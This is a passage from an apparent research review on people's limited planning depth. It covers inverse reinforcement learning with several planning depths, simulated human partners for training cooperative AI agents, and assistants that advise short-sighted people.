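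They then recorded how many gems each participant collected before first undoing a move, and compared these counts with 500 runs of each planner. In all eight groups of puzzles, the planner with the minimum depth needed was the best match for people more often than any other planner. A model that used each puzzle's minimum depth also ranked higher than any planner with a fixed depth.

This is weaker evidence for adaptation than it first appears. By definition, planners with a depth below 5 can't solve a depth-5 puzzle, so a person who solves it at the first attempt will look unlike those planners, whatever method the person used. The simple planners also made more regular choices than people did. When Eluchans and colleagues added random moves, the planners fitted people much better, but the adaptive planner was no longer distinguishable from one that always used depth 8. The best-fitting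 amount of randomness also rose with the depth a puzzle required. People may have planned further ahead on these puzzles and made more mistakes, or planned no further and sometimes been lucky.

Participants' routes between gems suggest another strategy, staying where many routes are open, which is a good precaution for someone who hasn't worked out the whole plan. Participants preferred points with many connections to other well-connected points, even when these weren't on the shortest path. Of seven ways to predict which points they would use, the shortest path was the worst. An observer who assumed full planning would think the detours pointless, or might infer that the person enjoyed them.

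Eluchans and colleagues don't claim to know how people choose a planning depth. Participants might judge how hard the grid looks, or start with a shallow plan and extend it until it works.

### Expert and first-time players

Board games allow much deeper planning. Four-in-a-row on a four-by-nine board has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, according to *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025). Van Opheusden and colleagues studied the game in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023). Models of such play search a tree of possible moves and score the resulting positions by how promising they look, much as Simon's chess player does.

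Eluchans and colleagues report that planning depth in games grows with expertise only up to a ceiling close to older estimates for chess. In those estimates, top players looked 3.6 to 5.4 moves ahead on average and 6.8 to 9.1 at most. Another study they cite put the average for grandmasters at 13.8, so it remains quite uncertain how far ahead even experts plan.

Beginners seem to look less far ahead. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, invented variants of tic-tac-toe and similar games, with different boards and rules. In one experiment, 302 people played each other at 40 of these games and tic-tac-toe, and nobody played the same game twice. The researchers compared three models on the 9,892 moves:

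- The *Intuitive Gamer* looks one move ahead and scores each resulting position by how much it advances the player's own line and blocks the opponent's. Better moves are more likely, as in the Boltzmann model.
- The *Expert Gamer* looks about five moves ahead and has a more sophisticated way of scoring positions. Collins and colleagues based it on models of skilled four-in-a-row players.
- The *Random Gamer* picks any legal move.

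The Intuitive Gamer, which looks one move ahead, predicted people's moves best. The average log-probability it assigned to a player's real move was 0.51 higher than the Expert Gamer's and 0.68 higher than the Random Gamer's. This means it typically made the real move about 1.7 times as probable as the Expert Gamer did and twice as probable as random choice did. The Expert Gamer predicted moves only slightly better than random guessing. The Intuitive Gamer also accounted for the largest share of moves in 37 of the 41 games. Tic-tac-toe, which participants already knew, was among the games it explained less well.

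The comparison of moves doesn't isolate depth, because the Expert Gamer also scores positions differently. Better evidence comes from a separate experiment, in which another 238 people read the rules and, without playing, judged how much the first player could expect to win. Simulated games between Intuitive Gamers explained 81% of the variation in these judgements, about as much as any model could, given how much people disagreed. Changing only the search depth made the fit worse.

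Beginners aren't always limited to looking one step ahead either. Towards the end of a game, models that searched further predicted moves about as well as the Intuitive Gamer. Players have fewer moves to consider by then, so each extra step takes less work, and some may also try harder when the result is close.

People also expect other beginners to be short-sighted. Collins and colleagues showed 314 new participants recordings of unfinished games and asked where the player should move next. The Intuitive Gamer's predictions were closer to their answers than the Expert Gamer's were.

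The same experiments suggest that researchers should be careful about assuming that players only want to win. Players rejected 59 of their opponents' 142 offers of a draw. They were willing to play on with slightly worse prospects if people had rated the game as fun. Researchers whose model leaves out enjoyment could mistake such a decision for bad planning.

### One reward function with several depths

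Kim and colleagues built changing foresight into an IRL method and tested it on people who had to act in real time. In one task, 52 people used the arrow keys to steer a figure across roads. They had 30 seconds to reach the other side and lost points if a car hit them. In the second task, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane road and scored more for driving fast. The researchers trained a separate model for each person and tested it on road layouts or traffic scenarios held out of the training data.

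Their starting point is *adversarial IRL*, which trains a reward function r and a policy π in alternation. It uses this quantity:

D(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)) / ( exp(r(s,a)) + π(a|s) )

D is the estimated probability that an action came from the person rather than the policy. If the policy takes an action with probability 0.2 and exp(r) is 0.6, then D is 0.75. One training step adjusts r to make D high for the person's actions and low for the policy's. The next step adjusts the policy to collect more reward. If the policy comes to act just like the person, D should settle at one half, because their actions can no longer be told apart.

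Kim and colleagues replace the single policy with four, which share one reward function but differ in depth. For pedestrians, the depths are 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps. For drivers, they are 12, 16, 20 and 24 steps, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. The policy with depth h learns to maximise, roughly,

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(h−1) r₍ₕ₋₁₎ + γ^h Vₕ

where r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on, with γ = 0.99. Vₕ comes from a *critic*, a network that estimates the value of everything after step h. Each policy has its own critic. Because all four policies share r, the method can't give a person one set of wants when they look two steps ahead and another when they look ten.

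The reward function and policies learn while all four depths count equally. Kim and colleagues then freeze them and train a *router*, a network that gives each depth a probability p(h|s) in each situation. The prediction is the weighted average of the four policies:

π(a|s) = Σ p(h|s) πₕ(a|s), summed over the four depths

When a car was next to the pedestrian, the two shallow policies waited about 38% of the time and the two deep ones about 23%. The deep policies stepped back or sideways more often. If the router gives the shallow policies a total weight of 0.75, the predicted chance of waiting is 0.75 × 0.38 + 0.25 × 0.23, or about 34%. Participants waited 36% of the time in these situations.

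The table shows how often each method's most probable action was the one the person took, in situations from the held-back tests:

| Method | Pedestrians (%) | Drivers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9 | 62.9 |
| One depth only (5 steps for pedestrians, 12 for drivers) | 61.0 | 65.4 |
| Four depths, weights fixed at the start of each attempt | 61.7 | 67.5 |
| Four depths, weights that change with the situation | 64.7 | 71.8 |
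| Several policies with switching, but no depths or reward function | 36.3 | 17.2 |
| Behaviour cloning | 68.9 | 79.4 |

### Does depth or flexibility bring the gain?

The full model beats standard IRL by 9.8 percentage points for pedestrians and 8.9 for drivers. For pedestrians, a single depth provides most of that gain (6.1 points), and changing the weights from one situation to the next adds 3.0 points over fixing them at the start. For drivers, a single depth adds only 2.5 points, and changing the weights adds 4.3.

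Even the 2.5-point gain in accuracy for drivers may have little to do with limiting planning depth. Standard adversarial IRL adds a learned term to its reward calculation that the depth models leave out. When Kim and colleagues removed only that term from the standard method, its accuracy for drivers rose to 64.4%, one point below that of the single-depth policy. Removing it made almost no difference for pedestrians, so the pedestrian task gives clearer support for a single limited depth.

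In one training run with drivers, the router raised the four policies' score from 68.8% with equal weights to 72.0%. But this shows only that switching between policies helps, and the policies might differ in useful ways for reasons other than depth. Having four policies also gives the model about four times as many parameters as standard IRL. Kim and colleagues don't report a fair comparison, which would train four policies of the same depth with a router.

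The method with switching but no depths does not fill this gap. It also learns no reward function, so a comparison with it changes several things at once. It did very badly, but that does not show that flexibility alone is useless, because the part of it that should separate human from artificial behaviour barely worked in the driving task. Kim and colleagues draw no conclusion from that result.

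It isn't clear that h measures foresight. In this method, h sets how many steps of observed rewards a policy's training uses before it relies on the critic's imperfect estimate of what comes later. If that estimate were exact, all four depths would on average give the same learning signal, as Kim and colleagues point out.

Kim and colleagues cite Barnes and colleagues' *Massively scalable inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (2024), in which a ten-step horizon predicted routes at least as well as an unlimited one. On a trip longer than ten steps, such a model needs something to stand in for the rest of the route, such as an estimate of the remaining distance or the smoothly rising reward that MacGlashan and Littman's method inferred. The ten-step horizon may therefore describe how much of the route the computer works out in detail rather than how far drivers look ahead.

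The depths that the router selected don't establish whether people's planning depth actually changed. Near a vehicle, pedestrians' estimated depth fell, while drivers' rose, and an account based on foresight could explain either change. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a person with a constant depth who made more random errors near vehicles could produce a similar pattern, which is how noise models in which β varies with the situation would explain it.

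Links with personality are also weak. More anxious pedestrians showed less variation in depth (a correlation of −0.295), but this link was no longer statistically significant after controlling for their scores. More impulsive drivers shifted their depth more near other cars (a correlation of 0.290), but the rankings of drivers by this shift differed widely between separate training runs, with correlations of only about 0.2.

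For preference inference, the most important result is that changing the assumed planner improved the predicted actions but changed the inferred preferences fairly little. For each person, Kim and colleagues correlated the rewards from their model with those from standard IRL. The correlations averaged about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, only a little below those between two training runs of their own model (0.80 and 0.87). All the IRL methods also received a built-in penalty for collisions, and in the pedestrian task a bonus for getting across, so they didn't have to infer these preferences from behaviour. Kim and colleagues don't treat the learned reward as the person's true one, and the experiment can't show which method came closer to it.

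### Networks that copy people's choices

Behaviour cloning predicted single actions better than Kim and colleagues' full model in both tasks, even though it doesn't model goals or planning. But the accuracy scores for drivers are misleading. Drivers did nothing on 79.4% of the test steps, so a program that always predicted "do nothing" would match behaviour cloning and beat every IRL method in the table.

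The probabilities each method gave to people's real actions are more informative. For drivers, the typical probability was 54% with behaviour cloning, 22% with the full model and 1% with standard IRL. A rule that ignored the traffic and used only the overall frequency of each action would reach about 46%. Limited depth made IRL much better at predicting drivers, but it was still much worse than this simple rule.

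Copying people's actions has weaknesses when the model has to produce a whole sequence of them. When the networks controlled the pedestrian from start to finish, the cloned policies got across 14 percentage points less often than the participants, who succeeded 52% of the time. Standard IRL succeeded 27 points more often than the participants, and the full depth model 8 points more often. This fits the idea that standard IRL plans better than people do. However, the comparison is sensitive to how actions are chosen. When the cloned policies always took their most probable action instead of choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities, their success rate rose from 14 points below the participants' to 7.5 points above it.

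A network trained on human choices can still help to test a theory of planning. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* (2023) uses networks trained on a very large set of four-in-a-row moves to estimate the *noise ceiling*, the best any model could do at predicting people, given that they don't always choose the same way. If a planning model predicts less accurately than a network, people's choices contain a pattern that the planning model misses. A model can also combine a theory of planning with a network that imitates people, as Jacob and colleagues' chess model does.

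A network trained to copy people's choices has no explicit reward function, even if it predicts those choices well, so an assistant that used it would still have to work out separately what the person wants.

### Testing whether the limit is fixed

The experiments support limited planning much better than they support one fixed depth for each person. Models with full search fitted people's choices worse in Huys and colleagues' task, and models with deep search fitted new players' choices worse. But people stopped searching sooner after losses, searched deeper with more expertise, and searched less deeply under time pressure. Eluchans and colleagues' evidence that people match their depth to each puzzle is weaker.

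None of these experiments shows that people ignore all outcomes beyond a certain step. *The Planning Horizon for Movement Sequences* (2021) estimates that people prepare about three to four movements ahead, but says a hard limit is probably not the best description. It suggests that people devote most of their mental resources to the next movement and less to each one after that, and that completing a movement frees resources for planning later ones. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025) considers the proposal that people decide when a deeper search is worth the effort, which would also make planning depth vary from move to move.

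An experimenter could look for a hard limit on planning by moving a reward of known value one step further away at a time. If people plan exactly three steps ahead, the reward should affect their choices fully at step three and not at all at step four. If they apply a constant discount factor, its influence should shrink gradually. If they rely on habit for steps beyond their planning horizon, a distant reward should still influence their choices, but those choices should be slow to adjust when its value changes.

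Averaging over trials could hide a hard limit on how far people plan. If someone's horizon is equally likely to be 2, 3, 4 or 5 steps on any trial, a reward three steps away is in range on 75% of trials, one four steps away on 50%, and one five steps away on 25%. The average falls gradually with distance, even though each plan stops abruptly. To detect the limit, experimenters would need a separate measure of how far the person looked on each trial, such as the clicks that Felso recorded or the eye movements that Eluchans and colleagues suggest.

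Kim and colleagues propose changing foresight within the same person, for example with time pressure. The experimenter could estimate a person's rewards and planning from unhurried choices, then keep the rewards fixed and predict their choices under a tight time limit. A depth model could change only h, and a noise model only β. The comparison should also include four policies of equal depth with a router, to show how much flexibility alone improves prediction. If changing h alone predicted the hurried choices best, including choices in new layouts where shallow planning and random error would produce different choices, that would be good evidence that h measures how far the person looks ahead.

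## Training AI partners with simulated people of limited ability

Developers can also use simulated people as practice partners for an AI agent. The agent plays a cooperative game with them many thousands of times before it meets a real person. The players usually share a known goal, such as a high score, so the agent doesn't have to infer a reward function, but it does have to cope with partners who overlook things, react late or plan badly. *Zero-shot coordination* means working with a partner the agent has never practised with.

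### Why copies make poor practice partners

Programs have learned to beat experts at Go and other competitive games through *self-play*, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why self-play works less well when the players are on the same side. Suppose an agent in a competitive game chooses a move that earns it 3 points against a perfect opponent, and 7 if the opponent blunders. In a cooperative game, the agent chooses a move that earns the pair 8 points if its partner replies perfectly, but if the partner blunders they get 1, the worst result in the game.

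Agents trained with copies of themselves also settle on habits that an outsider wouldn't expect. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the soup-making game Overcooked. In one kitchen with two pots, the agents learned to use only the top one. When a person started filling the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

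Carroll and colleagues addressed this problem by having the agent practise with a partner trained by behaviour cloning. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained one clone on half of the recordings. A second clone, trained on the other half, stood in for a new person during testing. The self-play agents scored far lower with this stand-in than with copies of themselves. The agent that had practised with the first clone did much better.

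With 60 real people, each paired with one type of agent, the advantage was smaller but still statistically significant. In three kitchens, the agent trained with a clone did better than the agents trained without human data, and in the other two it did about as well as the best of them. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people worked out the other agents' habits and adapted to them, which the stand-in couldn't do.

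These results don't settle whether a practice partner has to resemble a person. The clone behaved more randomly than a self-play agent, so it may have helped just by leading the agent trained with it into more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because a program that recalculated its plan after every move, and so could handle any situation, also did badly with the stand-in. The program seemed to plan for a partner that moved perfectly, but the stand-in was much slower. Still, they accepted that training in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost score.

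A poor human model could also do harm. A planning program that used the first clone to predict the second got stuck in loops.

### Half-trained partners and partners with hidden preferences

Recording people takes time and money, so later researchers looked for practice partners that needed no human data. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced *Fictitious Co-Play*. The researchers trained 32 agents by self-play and kept three versions of each: the untrained network, one that scored about half as much as the finished agent, and the finished agent. An agent that practises with all 96 meets partners with a range of habits and levels of skill. Hecate He (2021), writing for the technology site Synced, reports that this agent scored higher with people than rival agents, and that people preferred it.

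A half-trained network makes many mistakes, but there is no particular reason to expect the ones people make. It has also learned only to pursue the game's score, and people may want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes much more walking than onion soup. Every partner produced by Fictitious Co-Play made onion soup. When a person tried to make tomato soup, the agent trained with those partners ruined the soup by adding onions.

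Yu and colleagues give each practice partner a hidden reward function, with random weights on events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup. The partner learns to maximise this hidden reward while its teammate maximises the game's score. The researchers keep the partners that behave most differently from one another, add an equal number that learn to maximise the game's score, and train the final agent with all of them.

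Yu and colleagues' agent scored 278 with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, while three rival agents scored between 16 and 23. Sixty volunteers, divided among five kitchens, then played with the agents. They preferred Yu and colleagues' agent by a clear margin when they could play however they liked. When they had to score as much as possible, the group in a kitchen with three pots and several kinds of order averaged 383 points with it and 317 to 324 with the others. In two simpler kitchens, all the agents scored about the same.

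Yu and colleagues also prove that any policy that doesn't adapt to its partner can be produced by some hidden reward function. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that any behaviour fits some reward function, but here the ambiguity is useful. A short-sighted cook who never uses the far pot behaves like one who dislikes it, so an agent can practise with either. However, random weights on a few kitchen events will produce only some of these policies, and practising with those policies won't teach an agent when to point out the far pot. Laidlaw and Dragan's distribution over whole policies could also supply practice partners, again without specifying why people make mistakes.

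### Partners with slow reactions and coarse perception

In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) build measured human limits into the AI's practice partners. They use a version of Lunar Lander in which one player controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so neither can land the craft alone.

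On average, each simulated partner sees the game 80 to 110 milliseconds late, and its key presses take another 60 to 80 milliseconds to have an effect. It then has to wait 120 to 150 milliseconds before the next press. Like human reaction times, the delays vary from press to press and are occasionally much longer.

The partners also miss small changes in speed and tilt. According to Weber's law, the smallest change a person can notice is a fixed percentage of the starting value. Simmons and colleagues give each partner its own percentage, between 7% and 11% for speed, with a minimum threshold for slow movement. For example, if a partner with a 10% threshold last noticed the craft falling at a speed of 0.5, it acts as if the speed were still 0.5 until the real speed reaches 0.55 or drops to 0.45. The partner compares the current speed with the last one it noticed, so it detects a slow change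 once the total change reaches the threshold.

Simmons and colleagues trained 45 of these partners to land the craft on their own. Like Zhu and colleagues' simulated forgetful people, the partners learned to play as well as they could within their limits. They used the same discount factor as the unconstrained agents, so their planning horizon wasn't one of those limits.

In a pilot, 20 people who were new to the game played ten games each, alone. Simmons and colleagues compared their play with that of the 45 constrained partners and 45 unconstrained agents on 22 features, such as how long they held down each key. They measured the difference between two groups with the *energy distance*:

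E(X,Y) = 2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

On the right-hand side, E means an average, X and X′ are random players from one group, and Y and Y′ are random players from the other. The formula subtracts the variation within each group from the typical difference between the groups, so the result is zero only if the groups play alike. The constrained partners played more like people than the unconstrained agents did, with a distance of 4.12 from the human group compared with 7.41. They were still easy to tell from people, since two random halves of the human group were about 1.19 apart.

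The constrained agents matched people best on the length of side-thruster presses, which averaged 280 milliseconds for them, 299 for people and 47 for the unconstrained agents. But they began to correct a tilt after 131 milliseconds, faster than the unconstrained agents (146) and in less than half the time people took (286), so their built-in delay didn't make them as slow as people. They may have learned to anticipate, because the perceptual limits didn't apply to the craft's rate of rotation, and a network could use that rate to work out the craft's angle.

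The constrained partners may resemble people partly because they play worse than the unconstrained agents. People averaged 77 points, the constrained partners 109 and the unconstrained agents 286. Half-trained agents also play worse than fully trained ones, and the pilot didn't test whether half-trained agents resemble people just as closely.

### Why the score rises with unfamiliar partners

Simmons and colleagues then trained agents to control the main engine alongside these partners. They trained rival agents with three other kinds of partner: those from Fictitious Co-Play, a population of agents that practised with one another, and a single partner that learned at the same time as the agent. They repeated the training ten times for each method and tested every agent with 15 partners of each kind. The table shows the average scores:

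| Partners used in training | Score with the same kind of partner | Score with the other three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 203.4 | 266.6 |
| Population | 277.9 | 242.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 280.1 | 232.6 |
| Single partner learning alongside | 242.7 | 222.7 |

Only the agent trained with constrained partners did better with unfamiliar kinds of partner than with familiar ones. Its gain came partly from having easier partners, rather than entirely from an ability to adapt, because every agent scored lowest with the constrained partners, whatever it had trained with. For the other agents, the unfamiliar kinds included the constrained partners, which lowered their average scores. Judging by the published figures, without the constrained partners the Fictitious Co-Play agent's score would have fallen by about 22 points instead of 48, and the population agent's by about 10 instead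 of 35.

A fairer comparison uses only the kinds of partners that neither agent trained with. With these partners, the agent trained with constrained partners scored 4.5 points less than the population agent and 4.0 points more than the Fictitious Co-Play agent, but neither difference was statistically significant. It scored 27.5 points more than the agent trained with a single partner.

If people play more like the constrained partners than like the other kinds, scores with the constrained partners may best predict how well an agent would do with people. The agent trained with these partners scored 20.8 points more with them than the Fictitious Co-Play agent did. Its 10.5-point lead over the population agent could have been due to chance, even though it was the only agent that had trained with constrained partners.

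Simmons and colleagues plan to have 100 people play alone and with each of the four types of agent. As of October 2026, the study had ethical approval but hadn't taken place. It should show whether the methods rank the same with real people as with simulated partners, which researchers usually use to compare them.

### Partners who know only some ways of working

People may also know only some ways of working together. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) call a way of working together a *convention*, such as driving on the right. An agent that has practised only with partners who stick to one convention learns to follow its partner, even when the partner could have switched to a better one.

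ConventionPlay trains agents in three stages. Sriraman and colleagues first train a set of agents by self-play, pair each with every other, and group together those that score well with the same partners, treating each group as a convention. They then train adaptable partners, each of which practises with at least two of the conventions but never all of them. In an earlier version, they instead let each adaptable partner practise only with agents that scored no higher than a chosen level.

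The final agent trains with both fixed and adaptable partners. At first it can't tell which kind of partner it has, so it learns to try a valuable convention and see whether the partner follows. In a game where two players have to meet at one of six landmarks, it might head for the most valuable one, notice that its partner isn't coming, and try the next.

The table shows normalised scores on three tasks, using the versions in which every convention had a different value. The rival figure is the highest score among the other methods on each task.

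| Task | ConventionPlay, adaptable partners | Best rival, adaptable partners | ConventionPlay, fixed partners | Best rival, fixed partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the same action | 52.6 | 48.1 | 36.6 | 37.4 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 66.1 | 53.7 | 60.6 | 56.5 |
| Building an object together | 53.7 | 14.5 | 44.7 | 44.3 |

The rivals did especially badly with adaptable partners in the building task because each player often waited for the other to commit first. Testing a partner also takes time, so when a partner always chose the least valuable action, ConventionPlay held out for three to six turns, while most rivals gave in within three. Sriraman and colleagues reported a loss of 5% or less with fixed partners, but it was sometimes larger. In a version of the building task where only some conventions differed in value, ConventionPlay scored 74.3 with fixed partners and the best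 rival scored 81.3. All the partners were simulated, so nobody yet knows how people would respond to an agent that holds out for its preferred way of working.

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) limited how fast simulated partners could work in Overcooked. Each partner had to pause between actions, and the length of the pause depended on whether it was preparing ingredients or serving soup. The AI agent being trained could choose which job its partner did. After practising with many such partners, it scored higher with new ones than an agent that had practised with only one.

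Mon-Williams and colleagues could also read a partner's speed at each job from the agent's memory, although the agent was never explicitly trained to estimate it. This worked much less well for agents that couldn't choose their partner's job. Practice with partners of varied ability can therefore teach an agent to recognise what a partner is good at, particularly when the agent can act on that information.

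### Varied partners without human limits

Researchers have done more thorough tests with real people on methods that don't model human limits than on methods that do. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains a network on games played by simulated agents, people, or both to generate new practice partners. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds a second program that searches the generated partners for ones the agent being trained handles badly.

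Chaudhary and colleagues' program searches for partners with high *regret*, which is the partner's score with a copy of itself minus its score with the agent. A partner that scores 200 with its copy and 120 with the agent has a regret of 80. Searching only for low scores would turn up useless partners, such as one that stands in a corner and scores 0 with everyone. That partner's regret is 0, so the agent practices instead with capable partners it hasn't yet learned to work with.

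Chaudhary and colleagues had 40 people play with this agent and five others, including one trained with models cloned from human play, in two difficult kitchens. In the kitchen with a choice of onion or tomato soup, this agent scored 38% higher than the previous best method, which used the generated partners without the search. In the other kitchen, the two methods didn't differ significantly.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied the kitchens as well as the partners. They count over 700 papers on zero-shot coordination in Overcooked, almost all of which deal with new partners but not new kitchens. Their agent practised in randomly generated kitchens with early, middle and late versions of six partners. It also learned to predict what would happen next, which requires some idea of what the partner will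 do.

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported testing their agent with 73 people in two kitchens it had not trained in. It scored significantly higher than five other agents, including Fictitious Co-Play, although four of the five had trained in those kitchens. Participants also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating.

Zhang and colleagues' partners weren't unusually varied. On a measure of how differently partners act in the same situation, they averaged 0.30 across five kitchens, compared with 0.31 for Fictitious Co-Play and 0.43 for the most varied set. The good results with people therefore support the possibility, which Carroll and colleagues had left open, that practice in a wide range of situations can make up for not having a realistic human model. Varied settings weren't always enough, however. In a simpler game where two players had to reach the same goal, an agent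 trained by self-play with varied goal locations scored about half as much as Zhang and colleagues' agent when both the partner and the locations were new.

### Testing whether human limits help

None of these researchers trained an agent with partners whose planning horizon they had deliberately limited. Half-trained partners may be short-sighted by accident, and Simmons and colleagues' partners see the game coarsely and with a delay, but neither kind of partner has a fixed limit on how many steps ahead it can plan. Nor did anyone test how well an agent trained with simulated human limits works with real people. It remains unknown whether short-sighted practice partners would produce a better teammate for people.

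An experimenter could find out by training agents in the same varied kitchens, with the same number of partners and the same amount of practice, and changing only why the partners make mistakes:

- *Short horizon:* partners plan between one and ten steps ahead, then replan.
- *Random slips:* partners plan fully but make Boltzmann errors.
- *Half-trained:* partners come from earlier stages of training.
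- *Artificial limit:* partners have a limit that people don't share, such as forgetting where the pots are whenever they turn left.

The groups of partners should earn the same average score on their own. Otherwise, an agent might benefit only because it practised with partners of the right skill level. Another group could have a narrow field of view, to test limited vision separately from limited foresight.

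Tests should use kitchens where a short horizon and random slips lead to different mistakes. In Overcooked, a cook can carry only one thing at a time. A cook who doesn't look far enough ahead may regularly pick up an onion just before the soup is ready and then have no free hand for a dish, whereas random slips would cause this only occasionally. An agent that had practised with cooks who have short horizons could learn to fetch the dish itself.

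People differ greatly in skill, so each participant should play with every agent, as Simmons and colleagues plan. If the agent trained with short-horizon partners scored highest, especially with beginners, that would be good evidence that modelling this human limit helps. If the agent trained with the artificial limit did just as well, the benefit would come from practising with partners who make consistent mistakes, whether or not people make the same ones.

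## Assistants and feedback training for people who see or foresee too little

An assistant that has identified someone's limited foresight or vision still has to decide what to do about it. Developers face a related problem when they train AI systems on people's ratings, because raters also overlook things and misjudge consequences. Researchers have tested most proposed solutions only on simulated people. The main exception is a shopping study with 200 participants.

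### Advice that people can refuse

*Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) uses the example of a self-driving car to explain how a machine could help someone without taking away any of their options. A passenger who discounts hyperbolically asks the car to go to a vegan restaurant. If the car takes the shortest route, which passes a donut store, the passenger will take the wheel and stop there. A car that predicts this can take a detour.

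In their model, the machine proposes an action at each step, and the person either allows it or overrides it. Overriding has a cost, c, which represents the bother of taking over. The person assumes that the machine will agree with them from the next step onwards, so they override action a only if

V − Q(a) > c

where V is the value they see in their own favourite action and Q(a) is the value they see in the machine's.

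The machine treats c and how steeply the person discounts as hidden parts of the situation, and updates its beliefs about them whenever the person allows or overrides an action. Helping the person is therefore a *Bayes-adaptive* planning problem, in which the machine considers both what an action achieves and what the person's response will reveal.

On the street where the donuts are worth 4 and the café 7, a hyperbolic discounter one step from the donut store values the donuts at 2 and the café at 1.75. The person will stop the car there if the penalty for overriding it is less than 0.25. Suppose a detour that avoids the store is one step longer. At the start, taking it lowers the café's value from 1.17 to 1, so the person will refuse the detour only if the penalty is less than 0.17. If the penalty is 0.2, the person will stop the car at the donut store but accept the detour.

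Çelikok and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with a person who strongly discounted future rewards. When the penalty for overriding the machine was 0.2 or less, the person overrode it whenever they disagreed. Between 0.21 and 0.4, the machine first tried the direct route, then switched to a detour two steps longer after the person overrode it, and the person accepted the detour. Above 0.4, the person let the machine drive straight past the donuts.

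In another simulation, the person overestimated the risk that their moves would fail. The machine inferred the person's beliefs within about 10 steps, and together they scored higher than the person alone. When the person was right and the machine was wrong, the machine learned from the overrides to act much like the person.

*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) considers an assistant that knows neither the person's goals nor their biases. It suggests actions by asking "have you considered doing *a*?" and learns about the goals and biases from the person's responses. The simulated person first thinks of an action, then chooses between it and the suggestion according to the Boltzmann model. The person values both actions according to their own view of the problem, which may be biased.

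One task was to plan a day trip from 100 possible stops. About half of the simulated people would not consider adding a stop more than 500 metres from their current route. From 18 interactions onwards, people who received advice got better trips than those whose assistant inferred their preferences and then planned the trip itself. Assistants that assumed everyone had this bias against distant stops, or that nobody did, gave worse results than one that inferred who had it.

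In the other task, people who over- or underestimated demand managed stock for 50 steps. They scored 123.7 on their own and 185.5 with advice. An assistant that took over after inferring the person's preferences from ten actions scored 165.6. An assistant that knew the true reward function and made every decision scored only 187.6.

De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of the advantage to people's ability to ignore bad suggestions, whereas a bad automatic decision takes effect at once. But they programmed their simulated people to judge suggestions this way and gave the assistant the same model of them.

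This kind of advice wouldn't help the person in the corridor with a three-step horizon. To them, going left is worth 2 and going right is worth nothing, so with β = 1 they would accept a suggestion to turn right about 12% of the time, however good the restaurant was. The assistant would have to suggest something whose benefit they could see.

### Proposals that people can evaluate

A programmer may reject a large rewrite because checking it would take too long, even if it would improve the code. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, include this effort in the probability that a person accepts a proposal:

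P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(ΔV − ρ g(d))))

ΔV is how much the proposal would improve things for the person, and d is the proposal's distance from the current state. The function g turns that distance into evaluation effort, ρ sets how much the effort counts against the proposal, and κ sets how consistently the person responds.

Suppose d is the number of files changed, g(d) = d², ρ = 0.3 and κ = 1. A patch that changes two files and improves the code by 3 requires an evaluation effort of 1.2, so the programmer accepts it 86% of the time. A rewrite that changes five files and improves the code by 6 requires an evaluation effort of 7.5, so the programmer accepts it 18% of the time. An assistant that ignored this effort would take a rejection of the rewrite as evidence that the programmer disliked the design.

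Rejections can also be useful. A response reveals little about ρ if the proposal is very close to the current state, where ρ hardly affects the response, or very far away, where the person will almost certainly refuse. Zhu and colleagues prove that the response reveals most about ρ at a distance where the person is more likely to refuse than to accept. In their example, the person accepts a proposal two steps away half the time, but the most informative proposal is about three steps away, which the person accepts about 18% of the time.

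In one simulation, an assistant could make five proposals to get a user to their preferred endpoint, which was six steps away on one of four branches. When evaluation was hard (ρ = 0.3), an assistant that modelled the user's limits and planned two proposals ahead succeeded 51.5% of the time, compared with 21.5% for one that modelled the same limits but planned only one proposal ahead. When evaluation was easier (ρ = 0.18), planning further ahead did not improve the results.

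Another test allowed only two proposals. The assistant could use the first to find out which of two goals the user preferred, and it succeeded 81.5% of the time. A second assistant also planned two proposals ahead but assumed it would learn nothing from the first response, the same mistake the update-myopic visitor made when looking for a restaurant. It succeeded 55.5% of the time.

The simulated users followed the assistant's own model exactly. The number of changed files might be a poor measure of real programmers' effort, since changing one file can affect many others.

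### Raising a low discount factor

An assistant could instead try to change how someone weighs the future. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) studies people who have a long-term goal but find the steps towards it unpleasant. Its main example is physical therapy for an injured shoulder. A patient with a low discount factor skips the exercises because recovery is too far off to outweigh today's discomfort.

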